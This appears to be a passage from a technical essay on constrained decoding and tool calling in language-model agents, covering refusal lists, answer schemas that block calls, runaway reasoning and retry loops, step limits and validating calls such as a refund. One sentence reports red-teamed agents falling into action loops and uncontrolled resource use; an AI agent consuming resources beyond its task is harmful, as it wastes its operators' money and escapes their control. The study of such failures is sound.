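| `get_climate` | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The list doubles the probability of the word `none`, which is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof that a mask can't make a permitted answer less likely. But the total probability of declining falls from 70% to 40%, because the list removes the other two ways to decline. With greedy decoding, adding the list changes the model's response from always apologizing to always calling `get_weather`.

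In one test by Lee, Song and colleagues, who studied renamed tools, enforcing a list of names lowered the share of correct refusals from 83.6% to 60.9%. Comparing free text with an enforced list can't show what caused such a drop, because the list both limits what the model may write and ends the output as soon as the name is complete.

### Separating the list from the stop

*Repair, Not Improvement* measures the two effects separately. It uses 200 pairs of requests from MetaTool. Both requests in a pair have the same wording and come with ten tools, but only one of the two sets of tools includes a suitable one. The prompt tells the model to answer "None" if no tool fits. The study ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these requests in English and Korean, under three conditions:

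- **Free text:** the model may write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** the program stops the model at the first line break.
- **List:** the model has one line and must write one of the ten names or "None".

The prompt is identical in all three conditions. Each request ran five times with greedy decoding, for a total of 36,000 outputs. The table gives percentages for free text, one line and the list, in that order.

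| Model and language | Correct tool | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0 → 16.5 → 43.0 | 65.0 → 59.0 → 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5 → 6.0 → 38.5 | 64.0 → 44.0 → 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8 → 34.0 → 45.0 | 77.0 → 74.5 → 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9 → 30.5 → 41.0 | 73.0 → 61.5 → 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 12.9 → 66.6 → 72.5 | 57.0 → 57.0 → 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0 → 55.2 → 68.7 | 58.2 → 57.7 → 59.7 |

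Compared with free text, the list reduced correct refusals by more than chance would explain in four of the six rows, by as much as 29.5 points. It didn't reliably increase them in any row, but it improved the choice of tool in all six.

The 4B model's improvement of about 60 points comes mostly from how the study scores answers. In free text, this model often named several tools, which the study counts as wrong. Just stopping it after one line raised its English score from 12.9% to 66.6%, and the list added only 5.9 points more.

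The study predicted that the list would cause the models to lose more correct refusals in Korean than in English, because they would give the permitted English names less probability in Korean. But two of the three models lost more refusals in English, counting only requests that the model had correctly declined in both languages before the list applied.

### A loss and a gain that cancel

For the 0.6B model in Korean, stopping the model after one line lowered the refusal rate from 64.0% in free text to 44.0%, and adding the list raised it to 63.5%. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would have found a drop of half a point.

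With five runs of 200 requests, the 19.5 points are 195 more correct refusals out of 1,000. The list corrected 330 wrong answers in this row, so it must also have made 135 correct answers wrong, rather than simply restoring the same refusals.

Of those 330 corrected answers, 325 had contained no readable answer at all. Across all six rows, the list turned 698 wrong one-line answers into correct refusals, and 545 of these had been unreadable. None had been a correct refusal that the scoring rejected because of its word order. The other 153 had been readable but wrong. (The counts include repeated runs, so they cover far fewer than 698 different requests.)

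*Repair, Not Improvement* concludes that the list makes answers readable but doesn't improve the model's judgment. The counts support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, because the model still has to choose between ten names and "None". In the Korean row, it chose "None" for 330 of the 560 requests it had previously got wrong, whereas random choice would have produced about 51. However, the model could have copied "None" from the prompts without judging the tools, because every prompt without a suitable tool contained two worked examples with that answer. No prompt with a suitable tool had such examples.

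The kinds of error also differ, despite the nearly equal scores. An unreadable answer triggers no call, so a program can ignore it or ask again. With the list, every wrong answer to a request that no tool fits is a needless call. For such requests, the share of answers that named a tool was 17 to 24 percentage points higher with the list than with free text for the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

### Losses that the list alone shouldn't cause

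Removing other ways to decline does not easily explain some of the lost refusals. The study measured how much probability each model gave to first tokens outside the list. In English, the 1.7B model gave these tokens less than 13% of the probability in 320 correct refusals, but 70 of those refusals were still lost when the list was applied.

With greedy decoding, a model that was already going to write "None" should still have written it with the list, because the list allows it. Possibly the mismatch comes from the space before the word, since the study counted "None" as permitted with or without a leading space, but the engine may have accepted only one of the two. The study used a single serving program with one grammar engine, and its results may differ on another.

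The study tested the list only on raw text prompts, without the chat template that marks turns in an ordinary conversation. In a side test without the list, 9% to 65% of answers were unreadable in the raw format, compared with less than 2% with the template. A list would therefore have much less to repair in a normal chat application. It might also interfere more, because with the template the models gave more probability to tokens that the list forbids. They tended to begin by repeating the prompt's last word, as in "tool: None".

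### When the trade is worth it

Whether the list helps overall depends on how many requests have no suitable tool. Let *q* be the share of such requests, *g* the gain in accuracy on the other requests, and *l* the loss on these. The overall change is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*,

which is zero when *q* = *g* / (*g* + *l*). For the 1.7B model in English, *g* is 11.2 points and *l* is 26.5, so the list lowers overall accuracy once more than about 30% of requests have no suitable tool. This treats all errors as equally bad. If a needless call can send an email or spend money, the list stops being worthwhile at a lower share.

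### An answer schema that blocks every call

The opposite failure, in which an agent uses no tools at all, involves the answer schema. A request can include this schema alongside the tool schemas to describe the final reply. For example, the Oslo application might require a `summary` and a `temperature` in its reply so that another program can display them.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) report in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that combining tools with an answer schema stopped their company's agent, which analyzes inquiries from foreign buyers, from using its tools. In the main test, an American importer asks for a quote on 2,000 reels of LED strip lights, and the instructions tell the model to look up the importer's company on the web and the product standards in a knowledge base. Each model ran five times with tools only, with an answer schema only, and with both.

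All six open-weight models called tools in every run with tools only, and in none of the runs with both:

| Model | Where it ran |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SGLang and vLLM, two serving programs |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Local server |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Local server |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Local server |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Cloud service |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Cloud service |

GPT-5.4 mini, the only closed model in the test, called tools in every run under both conditions.

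Five runs of one request are too few to measure a small effect, but a drop from tool calls in every run to calls in none is hard to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more than 200 other requests with both features on, and it made no calls. It made no difference whether the answer schema had up to three fields or more than 20, whether the model was instructed to use a tool, or whether it was fine-tuned on up to 6,000 examples. The raw output contained no calls, so the parser hadn't missed any.

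Some replies fit the schema despite the problem, so a program that checks only the schema would accept them. GPT-OSS-20B mostly filled the required fields with empty values, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background.

### How the grammar blocks the call

Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang 0.5.9. The server passes the answer schema to the XGrammar engine, which builds a grammar and applies it from the first token of the response. They then checked which tokens the grammar allowed at three points:

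| Token | Start of the response | At a field name | At a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Quotation mark | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Opening angle bracket | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Qwen's opening tag for a call | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A Qwen model opens a tool call with a tag in angle brackets. Since the response must start with a brace, the tag's probability is set to zero, however high it would otherwise be. In the Oslo application, the model would have to start its JSON reply before looking up the weather, so it could only guess the temperature.

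An angle bracket can occur inside a string in valid JSON, as in "below < 5°C", so Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say it can't occur anywhere. But a bracket inside a string would be part of the reply's text and wouldn't open a call.

The mask also explains why fine-tuning didn't help, since the engine applies it after the model has computed its scores.

This trace covers one server and one model family's tag. The same cause is likely for the other models, since any marker before the opening brace would break the answer schema. Even a call written as plain JSON would usually break it, because the call's `name` and `arguments` aren't fields of the answer. But the two cloud services don't reveal how they enforce a schema, so the cause can only be inferred for those models.

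Li and colleagues also saw no calls with the required setting, which should have prevented the failure. vLLM guarantees at least one call with that setting, but Li and colleagues don't say which server they used for this test. If it was SGLang, their main one, their result doesn't contradict vLLM's guarantee.

A grammar can also clash with a model's other markers. In *tool_choice*, a bug report on Hugging Face, a user says that vLLM 0.24.0 crashed or hung with the model GLM-5.2 under the required setting but worked under the automatic one. The user suspects that the grammar for calls didn't allow one of the model's special tokens, probably a marker for its thinking.

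### A hypothesis about the model's priorities

Li and colleagues also propose a cause inside the model, which they call constraint priority inversion. They hypothesize that a model required both to fit a schema and to use a tool gives priority to the schema. They base this on replies in which the model indicated that it needed a tool, for example by setting a field called `need_search` to true, but did not call one.

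They present this as a hypothesis, and there is little evidence for it. A model that would have searched but couldn't open a call might write exactly the same thing. They also argue that the model must be the main cause because SGLang and vLLM gave the same result, but both servers used XGrammar, so the agreement doesn't rule out the grammar as the cause.

Checking the model's scores before the engine applies the mask would test this directly. If the call tag still scores highest at the start of the response, the model's priorities haven't changed and the mask alone prevents the call. Li and colleagues don't report these scores, but the mask they traced is enough to explain the missing calls on the server where they found it.

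### Calling tools first and formatting afterwards

The proposed remedy is to separate tool use from the answer schema. In the first pass, the model has its tools but no answer schema, and it can make as many calls as it needs. In the second, the program removes the tools, turns on the answer schema, and gives the model the results of those calls.

| Result | Both at once | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
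| Runs with a tool call | 0% | 100% |
| Replies that fit the schema | 100% | 100% |
| Runs with both | 0% | 100% |
| Tool calls per run | 0 | 5 to 8 |

The last pass requires running the model once more, and the model has to process the request and all the tool results again. The program can't avoid this by turning on the schema for the agent's last response, because nothing identifies a response as the last until the model has written it without a call. Li and colleagues don't say how many runs the table covers, and they count a run as successful if it contains a call and a valid reply, even if the reply is wrong.

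In the format studies by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, a second pass helped models reason. Here it lets the model write the call tag at all, so even a model that reasons equally well in JSON may need it.

A server can also fix the problem. In April 2026, two months before the study by Li and colleagues, he-yufeng described the same fault in *fix*, a proposed change to vLLM's code. According to the proposal, vLLM had already corrected the fault for the required setting but not for the automatic one. The proposed fix drops the answer schema whenever a request includes tools and lets the model choose whether to call one. This makes calls possible again, but the final reply has no enforced format, and the developer may not notice. The proposal was still open at the end of May.

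A better fix would use one grammar with two alternatives:

```text
output = call or answer
call   = opening tag, a listed tool and its arguments, closing tag
answer = JSON that fits the answer schema
```

The model could then start with either the tag or the brace, and the engine would enforce the matching schema. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes an "or" format that accepts any one of several alternatives, so the engine seems able to express this choice. A server would still have to build the combined grammar for each request. If the model may reason in text before a call, the grammar has to allow that text.

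### Services that offer both features

Anthropic documents using an answer schema and strict tools in the same request. In its example, a request to plan a trip to Paris includes a strict flight search tool and an answer schema with a summary and a list of next steps. Claude can call the tool with valid arguments and later return its answer as JSON. According to Seven Mental, an independent site that summarizes Anthropic's documentation, the answer's grammar applies only to Claude's direct output, not to tool calls or thinking.

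An answer schema therefore doesn't have to prevent tool calls, as GPT-5.4 mini's results also suggest. The failure occurs when a server applies the answer's grammar to the whole response.

Google's Gemini API at one time rejected requests that combined function calling with JSON output, according to Anirban_Majumder in *Function calling with a response mime type* on Google's developer forum. Developers could at least learn from the error that the combination didn't work. A reply in *Structured output for stateGraph*, a thread on the forum of the agent framework LangChain, says that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 describes the combination only for built-in tools such as search, as a preview feature. For a developer's own tools, the reply recommends making the calls in one step and formatting the output in another, as Li and colleagues do.

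*Fix anthropic xiangyu* (Zephyroam, 2026), a change to another project's code, contradicts Anthropic's documentation. It states that the answer schema constrained all of Claude's text and stopped it from calling tools, so the change removes the schema whenever a request has tools. The report is weak evidence against the documented behavior because it includes no test results and the project's own code could have caused the problem. A developer can check any service by repeatedly sending a request that clearly needs a tool, with and without the answer schema, and counting the tool calls.

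## Do format constraints prevent runaway loops or cause them?

A runaway loop repeats without progress until something outside the model stops it. The Oslo application could loop in three ways. The model could fill the location string with spaces and never close it, keep reasoning about whether the user means Norway or Minnesota and never make a call, or request the same weather report forty times. A schema can cause the endless string. It has no effect on reasoning before the call, and it removes only some of the causes of repeated calls.

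### Valid output that never ends

A mask keeps a valid ending possible, but the model still has to write it. Suppose a confused model has written `"location": "Oslo` and would now rather end its turn:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn marker | 0.90 | 0 |
| Space | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Without the mask, the model would probably stop and leave a malformed call, which the program could reject immediately. With the mask and greedy decoding, it writes a space, and if the probabilities stay the same, it keeps writing spaces and never closes the string. Random sampling would close the string after about five tokens on average (1 / 0.2) if the probabilities stayed the same, but they may not. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that once a reasoning model starts repeating itself, its attention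 shifts towards the repeated text, which makes further repetition more likely.

In August 2024 comments quoted by Willison, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that enforcing a schema makes failures "rarer but more catastrophic", because a model that goes wrong can keep generating valid text until it reaches the token limit. The developer may wait a minute for the output and has to pay for all of it. Sanders recommended strict mode in 99% of cases, but suggested that developers with a very tricky schema might prefer frequent, quick failures.

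Whether enforcing the format wastes fewer tokens depends on the token limit. Suppose that 10% of calls fail after 100 tokens without enforcement, and that with enforcement one call in a thousand runs to a limit of 16,384 tokens. Failures then waste an average of 10 tokens per call without enforcement and 16 with it. Lowering the limit to 500 tokens reduces the waste under enforcement to half a token per call.

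Diffusion language models have the same problem. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) enforces grammars on these models, and every output that was still invalid had run to the maximum length, for example by repeating spaces or line breaks.

A common remedy for repetition, the repetition penalty, can damage JSON. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by a number θ. But JSON has to repeat its quotation marks, commas and braces. Suppose the right token is one of these and has a score of *z*, and the next best token has a score lower by *g* and hasn't appeared yet. According to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), greedy decoding then picks the wrong token whenever

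*g* < *z*(1 − 1/θ).

With *z* = 20 and θ = 1.3, the right token can become less probable than the other even if it was originally about 100 times as probable. On 200 real-world schemas, a penalty of 1.3 reduced the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%. At 1.1, 95.5% were valid. A mask would block the invalid tokens, but the penalty could still favor new text over a closing quotation mark and lengthen the string.

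### What length limits can do

JSON Schema can limit the number of characters in a string (`maxLength`) and the number of items in a list (`maxItems`). If a location field is limited to 60 characters, the model can't fill it with spaces forever. To limit the length of a whole call, the schema has to limit every string and list and rule out unlimited nesting. The engine also has to limit the digits in a number and the spaces between parts of the call, because JSON allows any number of both.

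If a service rejects limits on string length, as Anthropic's strict mode does, an endless string runs until it reaches the limit on the whole output.

A length limit ends the loop but doesn't repair the call. "Oslo" followed by 56 spaces still satisfies the schema.

Some newer decoders also account for how many tokens are left before the limit. The decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many more tokens the output needs to reach a valid ending. If *K* tokens remain, it rejects any next token that would leave an ending more than *K* − 1 tokens away. The paper proves that this decoder always returns valid output if the limit leaves room for the shortest ending it has found. It also notes that raising the limit may not help an ordinary mask, because the model can keep opening new structures instead of closing the old ones. *TruncProof* (Kato and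 Tarashima, 2026) applies a similar method to JSON.

Guaranteeing that a tool call ends as valid JSON can be worse than letting it break off. If the tokens run out in the middle of an email, an ordinary decoder leaves an incomplete call, which the parser rejects. A decoder that always closes the JSON in time produces a call that parses, so the agent could send an unfinished email.

### Reasoning that goes in circles

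With structural tags, the engine enforces a schema only after the model opens a call. Before that, the model can reason until it reaches the token limit. The closing tag for reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the model has to write it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes never wrote the tag and kept reasoning indefinitely. Training can also make a model less likely to close its reasoning. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), small models that learned from a larger one in thinking mode soon stopped doing so and ran to the token limit.

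Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied looping on competition mathematics. They counted a response as a loop if the same long sequence (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in sampling, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

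Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. Suppose the training data continues with a useful step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned to distinguish the useful step from four other possible steps, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five 14%. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, because 30% is the highest single probability, and this returns the model to the same choice. More randomness reduces looping, but the responses remain longer than necessary, so the researchers call it a stopgap.

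Duan and colleagues wrote 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many decimal places and analyzing logical paradoxes. Loop rates ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on to 62% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 2025 competition problems that were not chosen to cause loops, the same two models looped 0% and 6.7% of the time.

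When reasoning models repeated whole statements, they usually repeated the meaning before the exact wording. Duan and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads the model's internal state. For a distilled 14B model, it predicted 76% of these loops, on average about 49 sentences in advance, but also raised a false alarm on 28% of normal responses. If 5% of responses loop, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. That may be accurate enough to trigger a closer check, but not to stop the model automatically.

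### Forcing the reasoning to end

Asking a model to think less does not reliably shorten its reasoning. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to use at most 256 thinking tokens, it used 433 on average. DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,000 tokens regardless of the limit in the prompt, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

A program can enforce a reasoning budget instead. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), the program counts the thinking tokens and, when they reach the budget, blocks every token except the closing tag. This is constrained decoding with only one permitted token, so here a format constraint ends a loop. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a version that lets the model finish its sentence and inserts the closing tag at the next line break.

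A model can keep reasoning after the program has inserted the closing ‹/think› tag. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested four models on mathematics and science questions, using two methods that insert the tag once the model seems to have settled on an answer. QwQ-32B later wrote a second closing tag in 34% of responses with one method and 23% with the other. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were only 1% and 3%. The text before the second tag often contained "Wait", a typical sign that a model is rechecking its work. In a closer analysis of one model, second tags appeared only when the program had inserted the first one.

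They also compared several remedies on a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Responses with a second tag (%) | Tokens after the inserted tag | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one tag | 16.3 | 1,252 | 73.3 |
| Insert two tags | 4.4 | 761 | 73.3 |
| Add a transition phrase before the tag | 0.1 | 444 | 74.6 |
| Insert one tag and block any others | 0.0 | 2,189 | 69.4 |

Blocking the second tag made the output look right but the answers longer and less accurate. Telling the model that it was time to answer worked much better. Training can help too. After NVIDIA trained Nemotron Nano 2 on shortened reasoning traces, the model consistently produced a single closing tag.

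A token budget should leave separate room for the answer or tool call. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), capping thinking at 512 tokens and allowing another 1,500 for the answer reduced truncation in nine of 12 combinations of model and task, compared with a single limit of 512. Part of the gain must come from the larger total. A budget can also cut off useful reasoning. In *ThinkBit* (2026), forcing an answer after 1,000 tokens lowered Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics score from 90.2% to 74.2%, though it raised the score of one heavily compressed version from 27.8% to 41.4%.

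None of these experiments tested tool calls. If an agent must make a call when its budget runs out, it may have to choose a tool before it has worked out which one it needs.

### Retries without a limit

Repeated calls usually involve the surrounding program as well as the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for programs that could repeat model or tool calls without limit. It uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. IAL-Scan translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description, maps which steps can lead to which others, and searches the map for cycles. It reports a cycle that has no effective limit and can either repeat a costly action or keep adding to the conversation.

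Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects. It found 340 possible cases, which a language model narrowed to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the analysis had missed. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

One case is the planner in LiteRAG. In simplified form, its code works like this:

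```python
success = False
while not success:
    reply = model(prompt)
    try:
        plan = parse(reply)
        success = is_acceptable(plan)
    except ParseError:
        pass
```

If the reply can't be parsed or the program rejects the plan, the last line discards the error and the loop runs the model again. With an unchanged prompt and greedy decoding, the model may well produce the same unusable reply every time.

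The other case is a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returns neither a tool call nor any text, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries. Each attempt makes the conversation longer.

Enforcing a schema would remove one cause of the LiteRAG loop, because every complete plan could then be parsed. The loop would still continue if the program kept rejecting the plans, or if the model kept writing one string until it reached the token limit and left broken JSON. In the second case, every retry could use the full limit. In NVIDIA's assistant, a schema for tool arguments wouldn't help with an empty reply, because there is no call to constrain. Requiring a call would prevent empty replies, but it would also stop the model from answering in ordinary text.

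The study found that code in 47 projects, 0.7% of those examined, could loop. It doesn't show what share of agents or runs loop. A program without a limit may never loop if its model always returns usable replies, and an agent with a limit of 1,000 steps could waste nearly all of them without being counted. IAL-Scan also missed at least seven cases that other methods found.

Live agents do get into runaway loops. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports action loops and uncontrolled use of resources after twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents running on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the study doesn't show how often loops occur in normal use.

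### Limits outside the model

An agent loop that runs as long as the model returns tool calls leaves the decision to stop to the model. A limit in the program ends the loop whatever the model writes. Different limits stop different failures:

| Limit on | Stops | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | A string filled with spaces | Many short calls |
| Steps | Endless requests for the Oslo weather | One tool that never returns |
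| Retries | A plan that never parses | Valid calls that achieve nothing |
| Time | One tool that never returns | Many costly calls in quick succession |
| Total tokens | A conversation that keeps growing | An expensive tool that returns little text |

Agent frameworks already include some step limits. LangChain has `max_iterations`, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds `max_turns`. But the limit has to cover the loop that repeats. Suppose one agent writes a report and another sends it back until it is good enough. Limiting the writer to ten steps per draft ends each draft, but the second agent can still ask for new drafts forever. Even if the program allows only five drafts, with ten steps per draft and three attempts per step, the model can still run 150 times.

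A limit on total tokens is useful because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. If the conversation starts with *P* tokens and each step adds *a*, then *n* steps process

*nP* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *P* = 1,000 and *a* = 500, 40 steps process 430,000 tokens and 80 steps process 1.66 million. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total.

### Detecting repeated calls

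A step limit can't tell a long task from a stuck one. A program can look for repeated calls by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of text, from each tool's name and arguments. Identical text always gives the same hash, and even a small change almost always gives a different one. In the table, letters stand for the hashes of five calls to `get_weather`:

| Step | Arguments | Hash | Caught as a repeat? |
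|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"location": "Oslo, Norway", "unit": "celsius"}` | A | First call |
| 2 | `{"location": "Oslo, Norway", "unit": "celsius"}` | A | Yes |
| 3 | `{"unit": "celsius", "location": "Oslo, Norway"}` | A | Yes |
| 4 | `{"location": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}` | B | No |
| 5 | `{"location": "Oslo, NO", "unit": "celsius"}` | C | No |

The program catches step 3 only if it sorts the arguments before computing the hash. It misses steps 4 and 5, although they probably request the same report. It should also compare each call with several earlier ones, because an agent can alternate between `get_weather` and `get_climate` without making the same call twice in a row.

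Some repeated calls are legitimate, such as checking every minute whether a file has arrived, so the developer has to allow more repeats for certain tools. Comparing the meaning of calls instead of their exact text could catch reworded repeats, but it might also mistake a correction, such as changing "Oslo, Norway" to "Oslo, Minnesota", for a repeat.

A stricter schema can make exact comparison more effective. The model can't reword the unit, because the schema permits only two values. If the location also had to come from a fixed list of city identifiers, all five calls would have the same hash.

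## What must the surrounding program still check?

A step limit can stop an agent that repeats itself, but a single wrong call can do damage before any limit applies. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. A customer returns a lamp that cost €49.00, and the model writes:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 4900.00, "reason": "returned"}}
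```

The program should run five checks, in this order, before it sends the call to the payment service:

| Check | What the program needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call parse? | The rules of JSON | Pass |
| Does the tool exist? | The list of tools offered in this request | Pass |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | The schema | Pass |
| Are the values plausible? | The order in the shop's database | Fail: the customer paid €49.00 |
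| May this agent do this now? | The shop's rules and the customer's account | Fail: refunds over €100 need approval |

The first three checks require no information about the shop. An engine that enforces the schema can do most of this work, except where strict mode has gaps. Without enforcement, the program has to do it all. *Tool calling & constrained decoding*, a tutorial, describes a program without enforcement that runs a Qwen model in a web browser. Its parser reads the finished text and reports broken JSON and a missing tool name as separate errors, so the program can tell the model what to correct.

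For the fourth check, the program has to look up the order. If the customer paid *p* and the shop has already refunded *r*, a plausible amount *x* satisfies

0 < *x* ≤ *p* − *r*.

A schema can set a fixed maximum refund if the provider supports number ranges, but it can't set one that changes with every order, so the surrounding program must check that limit. This check can't catch every wrong amount. If a customer only wanted €10 back for a scratch, a €49.00 refund is wrong even if it is within the order's limit.

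Even the right amount can fail the fifth check, for example because the return period has ended or the customer hasn't logged in.

### Returning the error to the model

When a check fails, the program can return an error message and let the model try again. Here it could write: "Refund rejected. The amount, 4900.00, exceeds the 49.00 paid for order A-1042."

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often such messages lead to recovery. They replayed Berkeley tasks up to a certain call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from there with different error messages. An agent recovered if all the simulated systems were in the right state at the end of the turn. The table gives average recovery rates in percent. The last column shows the result for the better of two wordings.

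| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing required argument | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 82 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 |

In the first three rows, the message made almost no difference, probably because the model can find the mistake by rereading its own call. Some of the remaining failures may be unrelated to the repair, since the agent also had to finish the rest of the turn correctly.

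In the last three rows, the cause is outside the call, and the message matters a lot. The excessive refund may belong with these rows if the lamp's price appears nowhere in the conversation. In that case, the program should state the price.

An error message can also make recovery less likely. When the login had expired and the message included an instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents couldn't do, average recovery fell from 82% to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra it fell from 75% to 6%, although its tool list included a login tool. Such advice is common in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. In 150 popular servers, Xu and Wu found 949 error messages with a recommended next step, and half of those steps depend on something the server can't know about the caller.

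Smaller open models need more help recovering from failed calls. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by whether the model should repeat the call, correct it or send the user a message. After a temporary error, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. When the serving software added a note describing the failure and the right kind of response, success on the explicit errors in one benchmark rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The note made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which had 24 tasks. The software inferred the type of error from the text, and a program that knew the exact type did better still.

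Recovery can be much rarer when hardware is faulty. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), which simulates such faults, agents completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed calls, depending on the model. Some agents detected that the intended change hadn't happened, and others compared their call with the schema.

Repairing only some of an agent's errors may do little to help it complete the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those where they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference, since they probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

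The program must limit the number of retries and make sure that retrying a refund doesn't pay the customer twice. As Woo and colleagues point out, a timeout doesn't prove that the operation failed. The payment may have gone through before the connection broke. If the program gives each refund its own identifier and sends the same one with every retry, the payment service can ignore any duplicates.

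Brady (2026) describes a complete design for validation with retries in *Springdrift*, a program for running agents over weeks or months. The model writes five kinds of internal record in XML, including safety assessments and summaries of past work. The program checks the XML against a formal schema, returns the error message to the model if it doesn't fit, and tries again up to a set limit. Brady says that models handle these messages well, but gives no recovery rate, and the only evidence is from one installation with one user. The design also doesn't show that XML is better than JSON, because a program can validate JSON against a schema just as strictly.

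### How repairs hide format drift

Instead of asking the model again, the program can repair the output itself. Many parsers add a missing bracket or convert quoted text to a number. Suppose the model writes the price of the lamp in the German style:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": "49,00", "reason": "returned"}
```

The schema requires a number, but the model returned the string "49,00", with a decimal comma. A repair routine that removes the quotation marks and the comma turns this correct amount into 4900, which is a hundred times too large but still passes the first three checks.

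Brady's main objection to successful repairs is that they let the program silently accept format drift. Suppose 1% of calls need a repair, and this rises to 30% after a model update. If the routine repairs nearly all of them, the share of successful calls hardly changes, and the developer notices nothing until the model makes a mistake that the routine doesn't recognize. Springdrift can have the same problem, because it "cleans" each response before validating it.

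The developer can detect the drift by saving the raw output and counting repairs separately from calls that were valid without repair. Test scores should make the same distinction. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of tool calls by models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, treats the repair step as part of the system it measures. It recommends a parser with exact rules, schema validation, a limited number of repairs, and rejection of anything ambiguous. A program following these rules could remove Markdown code marks around a call, since that doesn't change its meaning, but would have to reject "49,00" as ambiguous.

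A program that rejects every deviation can also discard correct calls, as vLLM's parser did with Kimi K2 calls that had a shortened identifier. The developer who found the fault proposed a more tolerant parser. Moonshot's API corrects the identifiers in the conversation before the model reads them.

### The same model on different hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests how well other hosts run Kimi K2. It sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. Schema accuracy is the share of tool-calling responses that fit the schema. Trigger similarity shows whether the model calls tools on the same requests as on Moonshot's API. Let *P* be the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made, and *R* the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The similarity is

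F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Because the model samples tokens at random, even repeated runs on Moonshot's own API score only about 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73%, respectively.

The latest results on the project's page are from November 15, 2025, so some hosts have probably changed since then. These are the schema accuracies, in percent, for the companies and serving programs that ran both versions.

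| Host | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fireworks | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| NovitaAI | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| DeepInfra | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| Chutes | 96.7 | 83.1 |
| vLLM | 76.0 | 87.2 |
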